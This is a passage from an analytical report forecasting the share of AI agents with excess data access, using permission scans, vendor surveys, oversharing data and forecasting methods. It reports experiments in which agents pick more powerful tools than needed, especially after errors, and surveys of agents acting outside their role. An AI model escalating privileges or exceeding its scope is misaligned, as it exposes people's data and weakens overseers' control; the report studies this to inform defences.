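and most of the 6,590 would be false alarms. In the second check, the researchers reviewed 300 of the flagged skills by hand and judged 94% of them to be real cases, which puts the share at about 9%. I would trust the second check more, since it used the flagged skills themselves, although reviewers who know that a program has flagged every case may be inclined to agree with it. The first check also included only 100 clean skills. The real false-alarm rate could easily be 2% or 3%, and the share would then be 7%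 or 8%.

For a forecast about data, the more relevant number is the 2,961 skills (4.3%) that collected or sent out more data than the task needed. The others ran unnecessary commands or other operations. If someone picked ten skills at random, the chance of getting at least one that collects too much would be

1 − (1 − 0.043)^10 ≈ 0.36

Wu and colleagues counted each skill once, no matter how many people had installed it. People don't pick skills at random, and popular skills may be better or worse than average.

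In 77% of the flagged skills, the excess came only from the written instructions, so someone who checked just the scripts before installing a skill would have missed it.

### Commands approved in advance

Developers who use coding agents often publish the agent's configuration with their code. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a security exposure in 409 (15.4%) of 2,660 such setups scanned in September 2026.

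Most of these exposures have little to do with how much the agent can access. In 260 setups (9.8%), the configuration named an MCP server package without fixing its version, so a later installation could fetch a different version, possibly one that an attacker had altered. That risk concerns which software runs rather than which data the agent may read.

The other exposures do concern permissions. In 67 setups, the settings let the agent run a broad class of commands without asking, and in 101, a skill gave similar approval while the agent was using it. One or both appeared in 165 setups, or 6.2%. A typical entry approves any Python program. Unless something else restricts it, such a program can read every file the developer's account can open.

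The 6.2% could be too low for coding agents in general. Only 533 of the setups had the kind of component where the first sort of approval normally appears, and 12.6% of those contained such an approval. Developers may also keep personal approvals in files they don't publish. The figure could also be too high, because Kapner and colleagues found the repositories through topic tags, curated lists and marketplaces, which favour people who promote their agent tools and may configure them more ambitiously. The researchers didn't test whether a project needed its broad approvals, so some of the 165 may be justified.

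Such a count can easily go wrong, and the team caught one error in its own. The scanner had flagged broad approvals for "find" because this file-search command can also start other programs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approval for "find" doesn't cover that use, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. The program the team had written to check the scanner contained the same mistake.

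Office software has a similar problem with connectors. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Permissions* that many third-party apps for Microsoft 365 request access across a whole organisation, for example to read and change its entire user directory.

### Surveys of the people in charge

Surveys of deployed agents rely on reports from the people responsible for them. The most quoted survey appears in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) questioned 202 IT and security leaders in August 2026 or shortly before, all from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% said their organisation gave agents least-privilege access. Cequence commissioned the survey and sells software for controlling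 agents, so it has a commercial interest in a wide gap between confidence and practice.

At least 61% of the leaders must have given both answers, since 94 − 33 = 61. Some of them may still be right. According to the press release, the organisations without least privilege relied on "broad standing permissions" that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. A standing permission lasts until someone removes it, but it needn't be broad. If the furniture agent had permanent access to only the parcel table, a manager could honestly report a standing permission and also be confident that it was narrow enough. The release doesn't give the question's wording, so it's unclear whether the answer people chose included the word "broad".

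The 33% in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) is a share of respondents, although the title presents it as a share of agents. Even as an estimate of the share of organisations, it would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way if EMA had sampled at random.

Alger also reports that in 65% of the organisations, an agent had acted outside its intended role. This had a measurable effect on the business in 29% of the organisations, and somebody caught it in time in the other 36%. An agent can act outside its role only if its credentials allow the action, so most of the organisations have probably had at least one over-permissioned agent. As with buckets, the rate per agent could still be low.

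Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human* describes a survey that asked which accounts organisations' agents use, something managers can report more reliably. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. A shared account needs enough permissions for every program that uses it, so each agent on it also gets the access meant for the others.

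### Permissions that employees never use

An agent that works under an employee's identity inherits all the permissions that employee has accumulated over the years. In March 2026 two security companies, Oso and Cyera, published an analysis of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) reports that workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells a product that narrows agents' permissions, and Cyera sells data security. Both companies say that agents will turn unused permissions into an active danger.

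The 4% seems to mix two different things. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), 4 in 100 workers did anything at all in most applications, and those who did used 17% of their permissions there. If everyone had the same number of permissions, the share used would be

0.04 × 0.17 ≈ 0.7%

The true share could be 4% only if active workers had more than seven times as many permissions as idle ones. That is possible, but the write-up may also have mistakenly given a share of workers as a share of permissions. Either way, most of the 96% comes from accounts that nobody used. An employee is unlikely to connect an agent to an application they never open, so the 17% is the better guide to what an agent would inherit, though it still leaves five in six permissions unused.

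Oso's way of counting also hides some excess. Anyone who can read a thousand documents and opens one counts as having fully used that permission. A separate measure counts individual records instead, and workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. Oso concludes that they have ten times the access they need. But a support clerk who opens 9% of the customer records over 90 days might still need access to all of them, because the clerk can't know in advance which customers will call.

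The sample comes from companies that already pay for tools to manage access. In Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), chief executive Graham Neray says the average company is almost certainly worse. That is plausible, but Oso has a commercial interest in the claim.

These figures matter most for agents with a narrow purpose. An agent that only tracks parcels will nearly always fail the written-purpose test if it runs under a clerk's login. So whether an agent has its own account may affect the result more than how carefully the company manages employees' permissions.

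### Old sharing mistakes in an assistant's answers

A workplace assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot searches everything its user can open, so a clerk's question about managers' pay can bring up a spreadsheet that someone once shared with the whole company. The permission check succeeds, but nothing tests whether the file's owner wanted clerks to read it.

Microsoft has observed that some employees prefer to share with large groups rather than name individuals. One user interviewed for *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025) said of what the assistant had found, "I never thought I had access to [this data]".

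The best available estimate of oversharing comes from Concentric AI, which sells data-security software. MyWorkDrive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Oversharing* reports that Concentric analysed more than 550 million records and judged that 16% of business-critical data was overshared, an average of about 802,000 files per organisation. With that many overshared files, most employees can probably open at least one that its owner didn't mean them to see. Whether an assistant shows them such a file depends mainly on what they ask.

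Concentric's later claim that Copilot "accessed" nearly three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025 is much less useful. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports that number alongside just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation. If both cover the same period, each interaction involved nearly a thousand sensitive records. No user reads that many in an answer, so the three million must include records that Copilot searched or processed without showing them to anyone. The headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) changes the claim to records that Copilot could reach, and neither version counts records that the wrong person saw.

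A survey by ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, comes closer. *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 29% of more than 850 IT and security leaders said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data they should not have accessed. HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that this data included HR records. As in the EMA survey, confidence was high, with 93% saying their rules for Microsoft 365 could support AI responsibly.

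The event to forecast is per user, and 29% of organisations could correspond to a tiny share of users. If each organisation had 1,000 people using an assistant, and incidents struck them independently, the share of users with a known incident would only have to be

1 − (1 − 0.29)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.03%

or about one in 2,900. The true rate is surely higher, because IT leaders hear only about incidents that someone notices and reports. A clerk who learns a manager's salary has little reason to tell anyone.

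### Microsoft's controls are mostly opt-in

Microsoft gives administrators several ways to find or hide overshared files. One, which Microsoft recommends as preparation for Copilot, is a default weekly assessment of the organisation's 100 most active SharePoint sites (shared spaces for documents). It reports, for example, sensitive files and links that work for anyone. But forgotten files tend to sit on quiet sites. An HR folder left over from a finished project could stay outside the top 100 for years, and Copilot would still search it. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* recommends that administrators set up further assessments for the sites with the most sensitive content, which helps only if they know which sites those are.

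A second control, Restricted Content Discovery, hides chosen sites from Copilot and from company-wide search without changing who can open them. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* says it is off by default for all sites and advises administrators to apply it selectively to high-risk ones. Hiding every site would make Copilot nearly useless, so turning the control on by default for all sites seems unlikely. It would be easier to turn it on by default only for sites that are open to the whole company and contain files labelled confidential.

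Until a change that Microsoft announced in 2026, the control also let files on a restricted site appear for users who had recently viewed, edited or shared them. This was probably harmless for most users, who already knew the files, but it would have mattered to someone who had once clicked on a link without noticing what it opened.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much any of these controls reduced oversharing. Microsoft or a large customer could produce one fairly easily by restricting a random half of a list of high-risk sites and counting how often Copilot's answers drew on each half over the following month.

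### When agents choose the more powerful tool

Experiments support a weaker claim than Oso's press release, which says that agents "will exercise every capability available to them". The original experiment, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), used 544 simulated tasks. For each task, the agent had three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for instance, it could use the ordinary HR form or write directly to the database.

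The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would have succeeded. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. In the 99 tasks where the powerful tools would expose more data than necessary, the median model did it 24% of the time. All the models are older than the ones companies would choose today, and the best already did well, so these rates probably overstate the problem for agents built on the newest models. But many companies run small open models to save money.

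Errors caused most of the escalation. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 tasks after one failure and in 35 after two. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with eight models in October 2026 and also tested the three smallest without errors. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with 56.6% when errors occurred. Real tools don't fail on every first attempt, so ordinary use should be closer to the lower figure.

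The agents behaved much like the engineer who widens a permission until the "access denied" messages stop. Their case is worse in one respect, because in the experiment they already had the more powerful tools, so nobody had to approve their use.

### Labels, instructions and training

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents behave better if they can see how powerful each tool is. They added a short label to every tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared the labels with a written instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after a failure, and with the labels and instruction together. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the large model that escalated most.

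| What the agent received | Powerful tool before trying every narrow one | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels mostly delayed the agent's use of powerful tools (second column of results), although they halved it by the original measure (first column). With labels, the agent tended to try each narrow tool once, get three errors and then use a powerful tool, even though a second attempt at any narrow tool would have worked. The original measure doesn't count such cases, so it understates how often some models use powerful tools. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% by that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks.

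The content of the labels matters. When the researchers labelled tools with their response times instead, no model escalated significantly less, and two escalated significantly more. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, labels with 30% of the values replaced by random numbers worked nearly as well as correct ones, so a platform could start with rough labels.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated, but it finished only 20% of the tasks, because it usually tried each narrow tool once and then reported the failure. Instructing it to retry raised the completion rate to 32%. An owner whose agent keeps giving up may grant it more access, which would defeat the purpose of the agent's caution.

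Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on similar tasks, which reduced its rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. General safety training made Qwen2.5-7B far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a narrow tool for a harmless one appear to be separate skills.

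### Rules that users write for themselves

Another remedy is to let users set rules in advance for what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

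One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model approved the actions it classified as acceptable and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
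| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested reading of private data that went ahead | 35% | 42% | 51% |

The group with its own rules did worst. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

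The rules themselves were rarely the problem. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps people who have just set up rules feel protected and look less closely at each prompt, but the study wasn't designed to test that. The two approval rates also aren't fully comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. The table's last row avoids this problem by including everyone in each group.

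The result is limited evidence for two reasons. Yan assigned participants at random at first but later recruited more people only for the group with its own rules. The study also used no real bank accounts, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be at home. Even so, users seem no stricter in practice. In their earlier paper, Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, though many of those requests were presumably reasonable.

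Only "never" reliably stopped overreach, and 10 of the 35 participants chose it for private information. A platform could make "never" the default for private information. People seldom change defaults elsewhere, so this might protect more data than asking everyone to write rules, but Yan's study didn't include such a default.

### Permissions for one task at a time

A company can also avoid the choice between broad access and constant prompts by giving an agent new permissions for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that does this in two stages. The system first uses a fixed list to remove the permissions that the user's department never needs. A small language model then predicts from the task description which of the remaining permissions the task requires, and the agent gets only those.

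Noyan gave each of 15 permissions a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk and measured how much of the total weight the system removed, compared with an agent that had all 15. The department limits alone removed 27.9%. Adding the prediction for each task brought this to 84.4%. The starting point flatters the system, since few companies would give an agent every permission. Against the more realistic baseline of an agent with its department's permissions, the second stage still removed

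(84.4 − 27.9) / (100 − 27.9) ≈ 78%

of the remaining weight. That is a large reduction, but the measure also rewards mistakes, because it includes permissions that the task needed. In 21% of the test tasks, the agent lost at least one of those. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the predictions halved that to 11%, but it also gave 42% of tasks something they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model. Before the tests, Noyan had set a limit of 10% for tasks that lose a needed permission, and neither model met it.

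Permission to read the company database accounted for a quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants, more than any other permission. A forecast about data access should therefore assume a smaller benefit than the 84.4% figure. The test also used only 100 tasks, all from an invented company with six departments. Real requests are likely to be vaguer, and an attacker who can change the task description can get the system to grant more access.

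Wu and colleagues tried a different kind of task-based limit on the skills they had labelled by hand. They rewrote each over-privileged skill so that the excessive action would run only if the user's request called for it. This reduced excessive actions by 88.6%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks in the test. The change seems to avoid the lost permissions that were a problem in Noyan's system. However, the agent's credentials remain as broad as before, so another skill or a malicious instruction could still use them.

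## Making and scoring the forecast

A rough forecast from the evidence so far is that 39% of deployed agents can reach data outside their written purpose. This figure combines Datadog's findings on ordinary cloud servers with managers' survey answers about their agents. It is only an illustration, because the weights behind it are judgements and other reasonable choices give anywhere from about 26% to 46%. In two years the share could be much the same or as low as 10%, depending largely on the defaults that platforms set.

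The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class for the event.
2. Discount the old evidence according to how much its cases differ from agents.
3. Add direct evidence about agents.
4. Apply a scenario for changes in defaults.
5. State a range, and a question that someone can check on a fixed date.

### Choosing a reference class

The first step comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1977). *Intuitive Prediction* distinguishes information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out, and finds that people rely mostly on the first kind even when it is poor. For example, a builder may judge each possible delay unlikely, yet the chance of at least one delay can be large. The builder can correct for this by checking how long similar buildings usually take.

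Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish.

Managers seem to judge their agents in much the same way. In the EMA survey, far more managers were confident about their agents' access than reported that those agents had least-privilege access. Their confidence comes from thinking about their own agents and the policies that cover them. Forecasting from a reference class relies instead on the record of other programs set up under similar pressure.

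Flyvbjerg says the reference class must be large enough for reliable statistics but similar enough to the case for a fair comparison. For over-permissioned agents, vendor roles in AWS accounts may be the most similar, but Datadog's test for them was very strict. There is far more data on employees' accounts, but people use permissions differently from programs. Cloud servers are a reasonable compromise because they run programs, their permissions come from an engineer or a default setting, and Datadog has measured them on two clouds.

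Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that reference class forecasting can't predict an outcome more extreme than any past case in the class. In a later review, *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues still list the method's validity and limits as open questions. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

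They also made a useful suggestion for new technologies, which is to forecast a different quantity. The cost of an unprecedented product is hard to compare with anything, but its percentage cost overrun can be compared with those of many other projects. Similarly, the number of over-permissioned agents in 2028 depends on how many agents there will be, which we can't estimate from the storage record. The share of agents with too much access is much easier to compare with that record.

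### Discounting the old data

The power prior is a standard statistical method for giving old data less weight. In Bayesian estimation, a forecaster starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of an unknown rate, and updates it as data arrive. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, build the prior from an earlier study. They take the likelihood of the old data (how probable those data would be at each possible rate) and raise it to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. The old data count in full when a₀ is 1 and not at all when it is 0. *Power priors for replication studies* describes the values in between as a compromise between these extremes.

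The arithmetic is simple when each case either has the problem or doesn't. If the old study found x cases with the problem and y without, the prior is a Beta distribution, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets out:

Beta(a₀x + c, a₀y + d)

Here c and d represent what the forecaster believed before the old study, and both can be close to zero. The first number in the brackets acts as a count of cases with the problem, and the second as a count of cases without it. Suppose an old study found that 50 of 200 servers had too much access, and the forecaster sets a₀ at 0.1. With c and d close to zero, the prior is about Beta(5, 15). Its mean is still 25%, but it has only the weight of data from 20 servers.

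The forecaster has to choose a₀ because the old data don't determine it, and the choice can decide the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 183 patients, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. When the earlier trial had an average weight of 0.02, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.82 to 0.57, where a negative number means fewer deaths and less progression to AIDS, so the drug could have helped or harmed. With a weight of 0.53, the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.01, which just excludes harm. They recommend repeating the analysis with several choices instead of relying on one.

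### How agents differ from buckets

The size of the discount should depend on how agents differ from the older cases. Five differences seem likely to matter, and some raise the forecast while others lower it.

| Difference | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owners make some buckets public on purpose | Down, for open agents | A raw bucket rate includes choices as well as mistakes. Some owners open agents on purpose too, so the correction should be small |
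| Agents inherit access | Up, for over-permissioned agents and oversharing assistants | An agent that runs under a person's login or an old service account starts with everything that account can reach |
| People who aren't engineers deploy agents | Up, for all three events | They may never see the permission settings, or may accept whatever the platform suggests |
| Outsiders can't see excess permissions | Up over time, with a wider range | Researchers and journalists found open buckets and embarrassed some owners into closing them. They can't do this for an agent's credentials |
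| A few platforms can change defaults for everyone | Down if they choose safe ones, with a wider range | One change could reach most new agents within a year, but a bad default could spread just as fast |

The EMA survey gives some support for the third row. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), companies use agents in customer support as well as in software development and security. Chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of deployments, and security chiefs approve 15.8%.

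Nobody has measured how much each difference matters. Adding a few points for each row marked "up" would also count some differences twice, because a survey about agents already includes agents that inherited access and agents that a sales team set up. The list is more useful as a guide to how far to discount the old data and as a reason for a wide range.

### A worked forecast for over-permissioned agents

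The old evidence is Datadog's 2024 finding that 18% of AWS servers and 33% of Google Cloud servers had too much access, which gives a midpoint of about 25%. The AWS figure alone would probably be too low, because Datadog's test misses programs with only slightly too much access.

These servers get the weight of 20 cases, which gives Beta(5, 15). The weight is small because servers may be a poor guide to agents, not because of sample size. Datadog examined the servers of thousands of organisations, so chance error in its percentages is tiny. With a weight of 20, someone who knew only the server figures would be 80% sure that the share for agents lies between about 13% and 38%. A forecaster who finds that range too narrow should choose a smaller weight.

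The direct evidence is the two-thirds of managers in the EMA survey who did not report least-privilege access. SecureWorld gives the breakdown.

| How the organisation gives agents access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 32.7% |
| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad standing access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
| The full permissions of whoever deployed the agent | Nearly 11% |
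| No consistent process | Almost 9% |

The survey is given the weight of 10 cases, about a twentieth of its 202 respondents, because it counts managers rather than agents and its sponsor, Cequence Security, sells a remedy. TechInformed also describes the answers as being about new agents, which leaves out older ones, and 47% of the organisations could not reliably list all their agents, so many managers must have been describing a policy rather than what they had checked.

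Adding 10 cases, of which 67% have the problem, gives

5 + 6.7 = 11.7 cases with too much access

15 + 3.3 = 18.3 cases without

The result is Beta(11.7, 18.3). Its mean is 11.7 / 30 = 39%, with an 80% range of roughly 28% to 50%.

Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive forecasts has the same form. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky estimate the correlation between forecasts and sales at about 0.6, which gives a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The forecast for agents starts at the 25% for servers and moves a third of the way towards the survey's 67%, to about 39%, because the survey supplies 10 of the 30 cases. A forecaster who gave the survey the same 0.6 weight as the editor's judgement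 would arrive at 50%.

The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Mean | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 28–50% |
| Survey weight of 5 | 33% | 22–46% |
| Survey weight of 20 | 46% | 36–56% |
| Servers at 17.6%, the AWS figure for excessive data access | 34% | 23–45% |
| Servers at 33%, the Google Cloud figure | 44% | 33–56% |
| Survey at 28% instead of 67% | 26% | 16–36% |

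The last row makes the biggest difference. It leaves out the managers who chose broad access with periodic reviews, on the generous assumption that the reviews remove any access an agent doesn't need. The forecast depends more on how one interprets that answer than on how much weight one gives the survey, so knowing the answer's exact wording would help a forecaster more than another hundred respondents would.

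The 80% range is also too narrow. It excludes both of the figures used to calculate it, 25% and 67%, and the calculation implies that the true share has well under a 1% chance of being as high as the survey's figure. The two sources disagree mainly because one measured permissions and the other asked managers about their practices, but the formula treats the gap as chance variation between small samples. Doubling the survey's weight even shrinks the range, although it adds no new information.

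People's own ranges also tend to be too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. They cite a 1969 study by Alpert and Raiffa, which found that telling people to widen their ranges hardly helps. For agents, it seems sensible to keep 39% as the middle estimate but widen the 80% range to roughly 20–60%.

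A company forecasting what share of its own agents will be given too much data access needs an even wider range, because companies differ from one another. Knowing the company well narrows the range less than one might expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of ρ between forecasts and outcomes multiplies the range's width by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%.

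### The same forecast two years ahead

Storage offers two very different precedents for what a safer default might do. On S3 the public share barely moved in the year that Datadog measured, which would leave the forecast at 39%. On Azure, Datadog measured 5% in 2023 and 2.6% in 2024, and Datadog Security Labs reported 1.3% in October 2025. Over those two years the share fell to about a quarter of its starting value:

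1.3 / 5 = 0.26

39% × 0.26 ≈ 10%

Datadog's server figures are a third kind of precedent, because they concern permissions and cover a period without a comparable new block. The server and S3 figures each cover only one year of change, so the table assumes the same change in the second year.

| Precedent | Change over two years | Agents with too much access |
|---|---|---|
| S3 public buckets | × 1.0 | 39% |
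| Google Cloud servers with sensitive permissions (37% to 33% in a year) | × 0.80 | 31% |
| AWS servers with excessive permissions (23% to 18% in a year) | × 0.61 | 24% |
| Azure public containers | × 0.26 | 10% |

The S3 and Azure results give the range of outcomes after changes to storage defaults, but the future rate for agents could fall outside that range. To get a fall as large as Azure's, agent platforms would need a default that most people leave unchanged. Blocking public access to storage inconveniences few owners, because most containers have no reason to be public. An agent always needs some data, so a platform that blocked everything would make people choose permissions in a hurry. The platform would instead have to offer a narrow permission that works the first time, which is much harder to design. GitHub's read-only token is closer to that than any storage block, but nobody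 has published a measurement of its effect.

The share could also exceed 39%. In 2024 Datadog found that at least 6% of organisations ran servers in the AWS account that controls all their others, a practice AWS advises against. Datadog's 2026 report puts this at 14%, up from 9% a year earlier. Some bad habits evidently spread even while security in general improves. Abandoned agents could add to the total. SecureWorld reports that companies had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, often without cancelling the agents' credentials.

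Because AI agents are new, a changed default would reach most of them quickly. If a platform changed its default in early 2027, the new default would cover most of the agents running at the end of 2028, provided that companies replace agents' identities when they replace the agents.

Someone who needs a single number could assign probabilities to the scenarios. Giving the Azure result a one-in-five chance and the S3 result the rest yields

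0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 39% ≈ 33%

Two conditional forecasts are more informative than a single overall forecast, for example 15% if the three largest agent platforms make narrow access the default by the end of 2027 and 37% if they don't. These numbers are also guesses. Only the forecast whose condition is met will need scoring, and readers can substitute their own guess about what the platforms will do.

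### Inputs for the other two events

There is already direct evidence about open agents, so the bucket counts need little weight. Tests of running MCP servers found that 23% (Padilla) to 41% (Zhou and colleagues) let strangers use their tools, so a forecast that someone will check with an outside scan should start at about 32%. Adding the 10% rate from outside scans of buckets, with a quarter of the weight of the server tests, would lower the forecast to about 28%. This small change is hard to justify when two teams have tested the servers themselves. A forecast for another product should start from that product's own rate where one exists, since Ollama's rate was about 150 times Open WebUI's.

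The old record is more useful for estimating how many of these servers expose anything sensitive. If open tool servers resemble public buckets, about 9% of them do:

32% × 9% ≈ 3%

So about 3 in 100 reachable MCP servers would give strangers sensitive data. Multiplying the lowest inputs (23% and 5%) gives about 1%, and multiplying the highest (41% and 21%) gives about 9%. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that servers resemble buckets. Zhou and colleagues found mostly tests and demonstrations among the open servers they sampled, which suggests a lower figure, but a real tool server can give access to a whole database, while a bucket holds only its own files.

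The forecast for oversharing assistants has the weakest basis, because no study has measured the event itself or anything close to it. Most of the record on share links consists of counts with no total to divide by. ShareGate's survey result works out to a rate of about 0.03% per user for incidents that somebody noticed, while Concentric's data suggest that most employees can open at least one overshared file. That range is too wide to be useful.

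Giving these figures weights wouldn't help, because a Beta distribution requires counts of cases with and without the problem, and nobody has made those counts. A forecaster could instead break the event into steps. For example, if 80% of users can open an overshared file and 5% of those users ask a question in a given year that brings up the file, the rate is 4% a year. The 80% has some indirect support. The 5% is invented, and 0.5% or 50% would be just as easy to defend.

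Until someone measures that second step, it is better to forecast something else, such as the share of leaders who report an incident in any repeat of ShareGate's survey. The result would reveal little about users, but the forecast could at least be scored. Microsoft or a large customer could measure the real event by having file owners review a random sample of the files that an assistant used in its answers.

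### A question that someone can answer

A forecast can be scored only if people agree in advance on how to determine the answer. The question needs a named source, a date, a unit and a definition. For example, "Will agents have too much access in 2028?" gives a year but no source, unit or definition.

The choice of source matters because similar surveys give different results. EMA found that agents had acted outside their intended scope in 65% of organisations. Four months earlier, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) had put the figure at 53%, in a survey that the security company Zenity commissioned. The difference probably comes from the samples and the wording. A question asking whether the figure was above 60% would have resolved yes using EMA's survey and no using Cloud Security Alliance's.

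A named source can also stop publishing the number. Datadog's 2024 edition reported public buckets and overprivileged servers, but the 2026 edition reports neither, so a forecasting question about those figures in 2026 would have had no answer. A good question therefore includes a second source, or a rule that voids the question if the first source drops the figure. It should also fix the definition, since Datadog narrowed its definition of a public bucket between 2022 and 2024.

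Questions about organisations are less useful than questions about agents. SecureWorld reports that more than 43% of the surveyed organisations ran between 6 and 20 agents and nearly 40% ran more. If each agent independently had a 39% chance of too much access, an organisation with six would have at least one such agent with probability

1 − 0.61^6 ≈ 0.95

Clustering would lower this, but most organisations would probably still answer yes whether the rate per agent was 30% or 50%, so their answers couldn't show whether a forecast was good or bad.

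The best source of data on over-permissioned agents would be an audit in which two reviewers compared the credentials of 200 randomly chosen agents with their written purposes. A large platform could run one on its own customers' agents. No such audit seems to exist, so for now a forecaster has to use a substitute, such as a repeat of the EMA question. Open tool servers are much easier to measure, because any research team can repeat an earlier test.

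### Scoring with the Brier score

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

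One way to score a forecast of a percentage is to split it into yes-or-no questions. The worked forecast implies a 10% chance that the share is below 28%, about a 50% chance that it is below 39%, and a 90% chance that it is below 50%. If an audit finds 45%, the answers to those three questions are no, no and yes.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 28%? | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
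| Below 39%? | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Below 50%? | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.09 |

Someone who accepted the survey's 67% without adjustment, and gave each of the three only a 5% chance, would score 0.30. That is worse than saying 50% every time, because the 5% forecast was badly wrong for the third.

Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse 0.25. Exaggerating improves the score if the event happens, but worsens it by more if it doesn't.

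One good score is weak evidence of skill because the three questions in the table all depend on a single audit, so luck could affect all three scores together. An audit of 200 agents has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky note that weather forecasters set accurate ranges for the next day's temperature, and attribute this to frequent repetition and quick feedback. Forecasters of agent access could get similar practice by answering a new question every three months about the share of open MCP servers. Their record would also help readers decide how much to trust a forecast for 2028, which can't be scored for two years.

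### What should change the forecast

A modest amount of direct measurement should outweigh everything in the worked forecast. If somebody audited 50 agents chosen at random from many companies and found that 10 had too much access, each agent could count in full:

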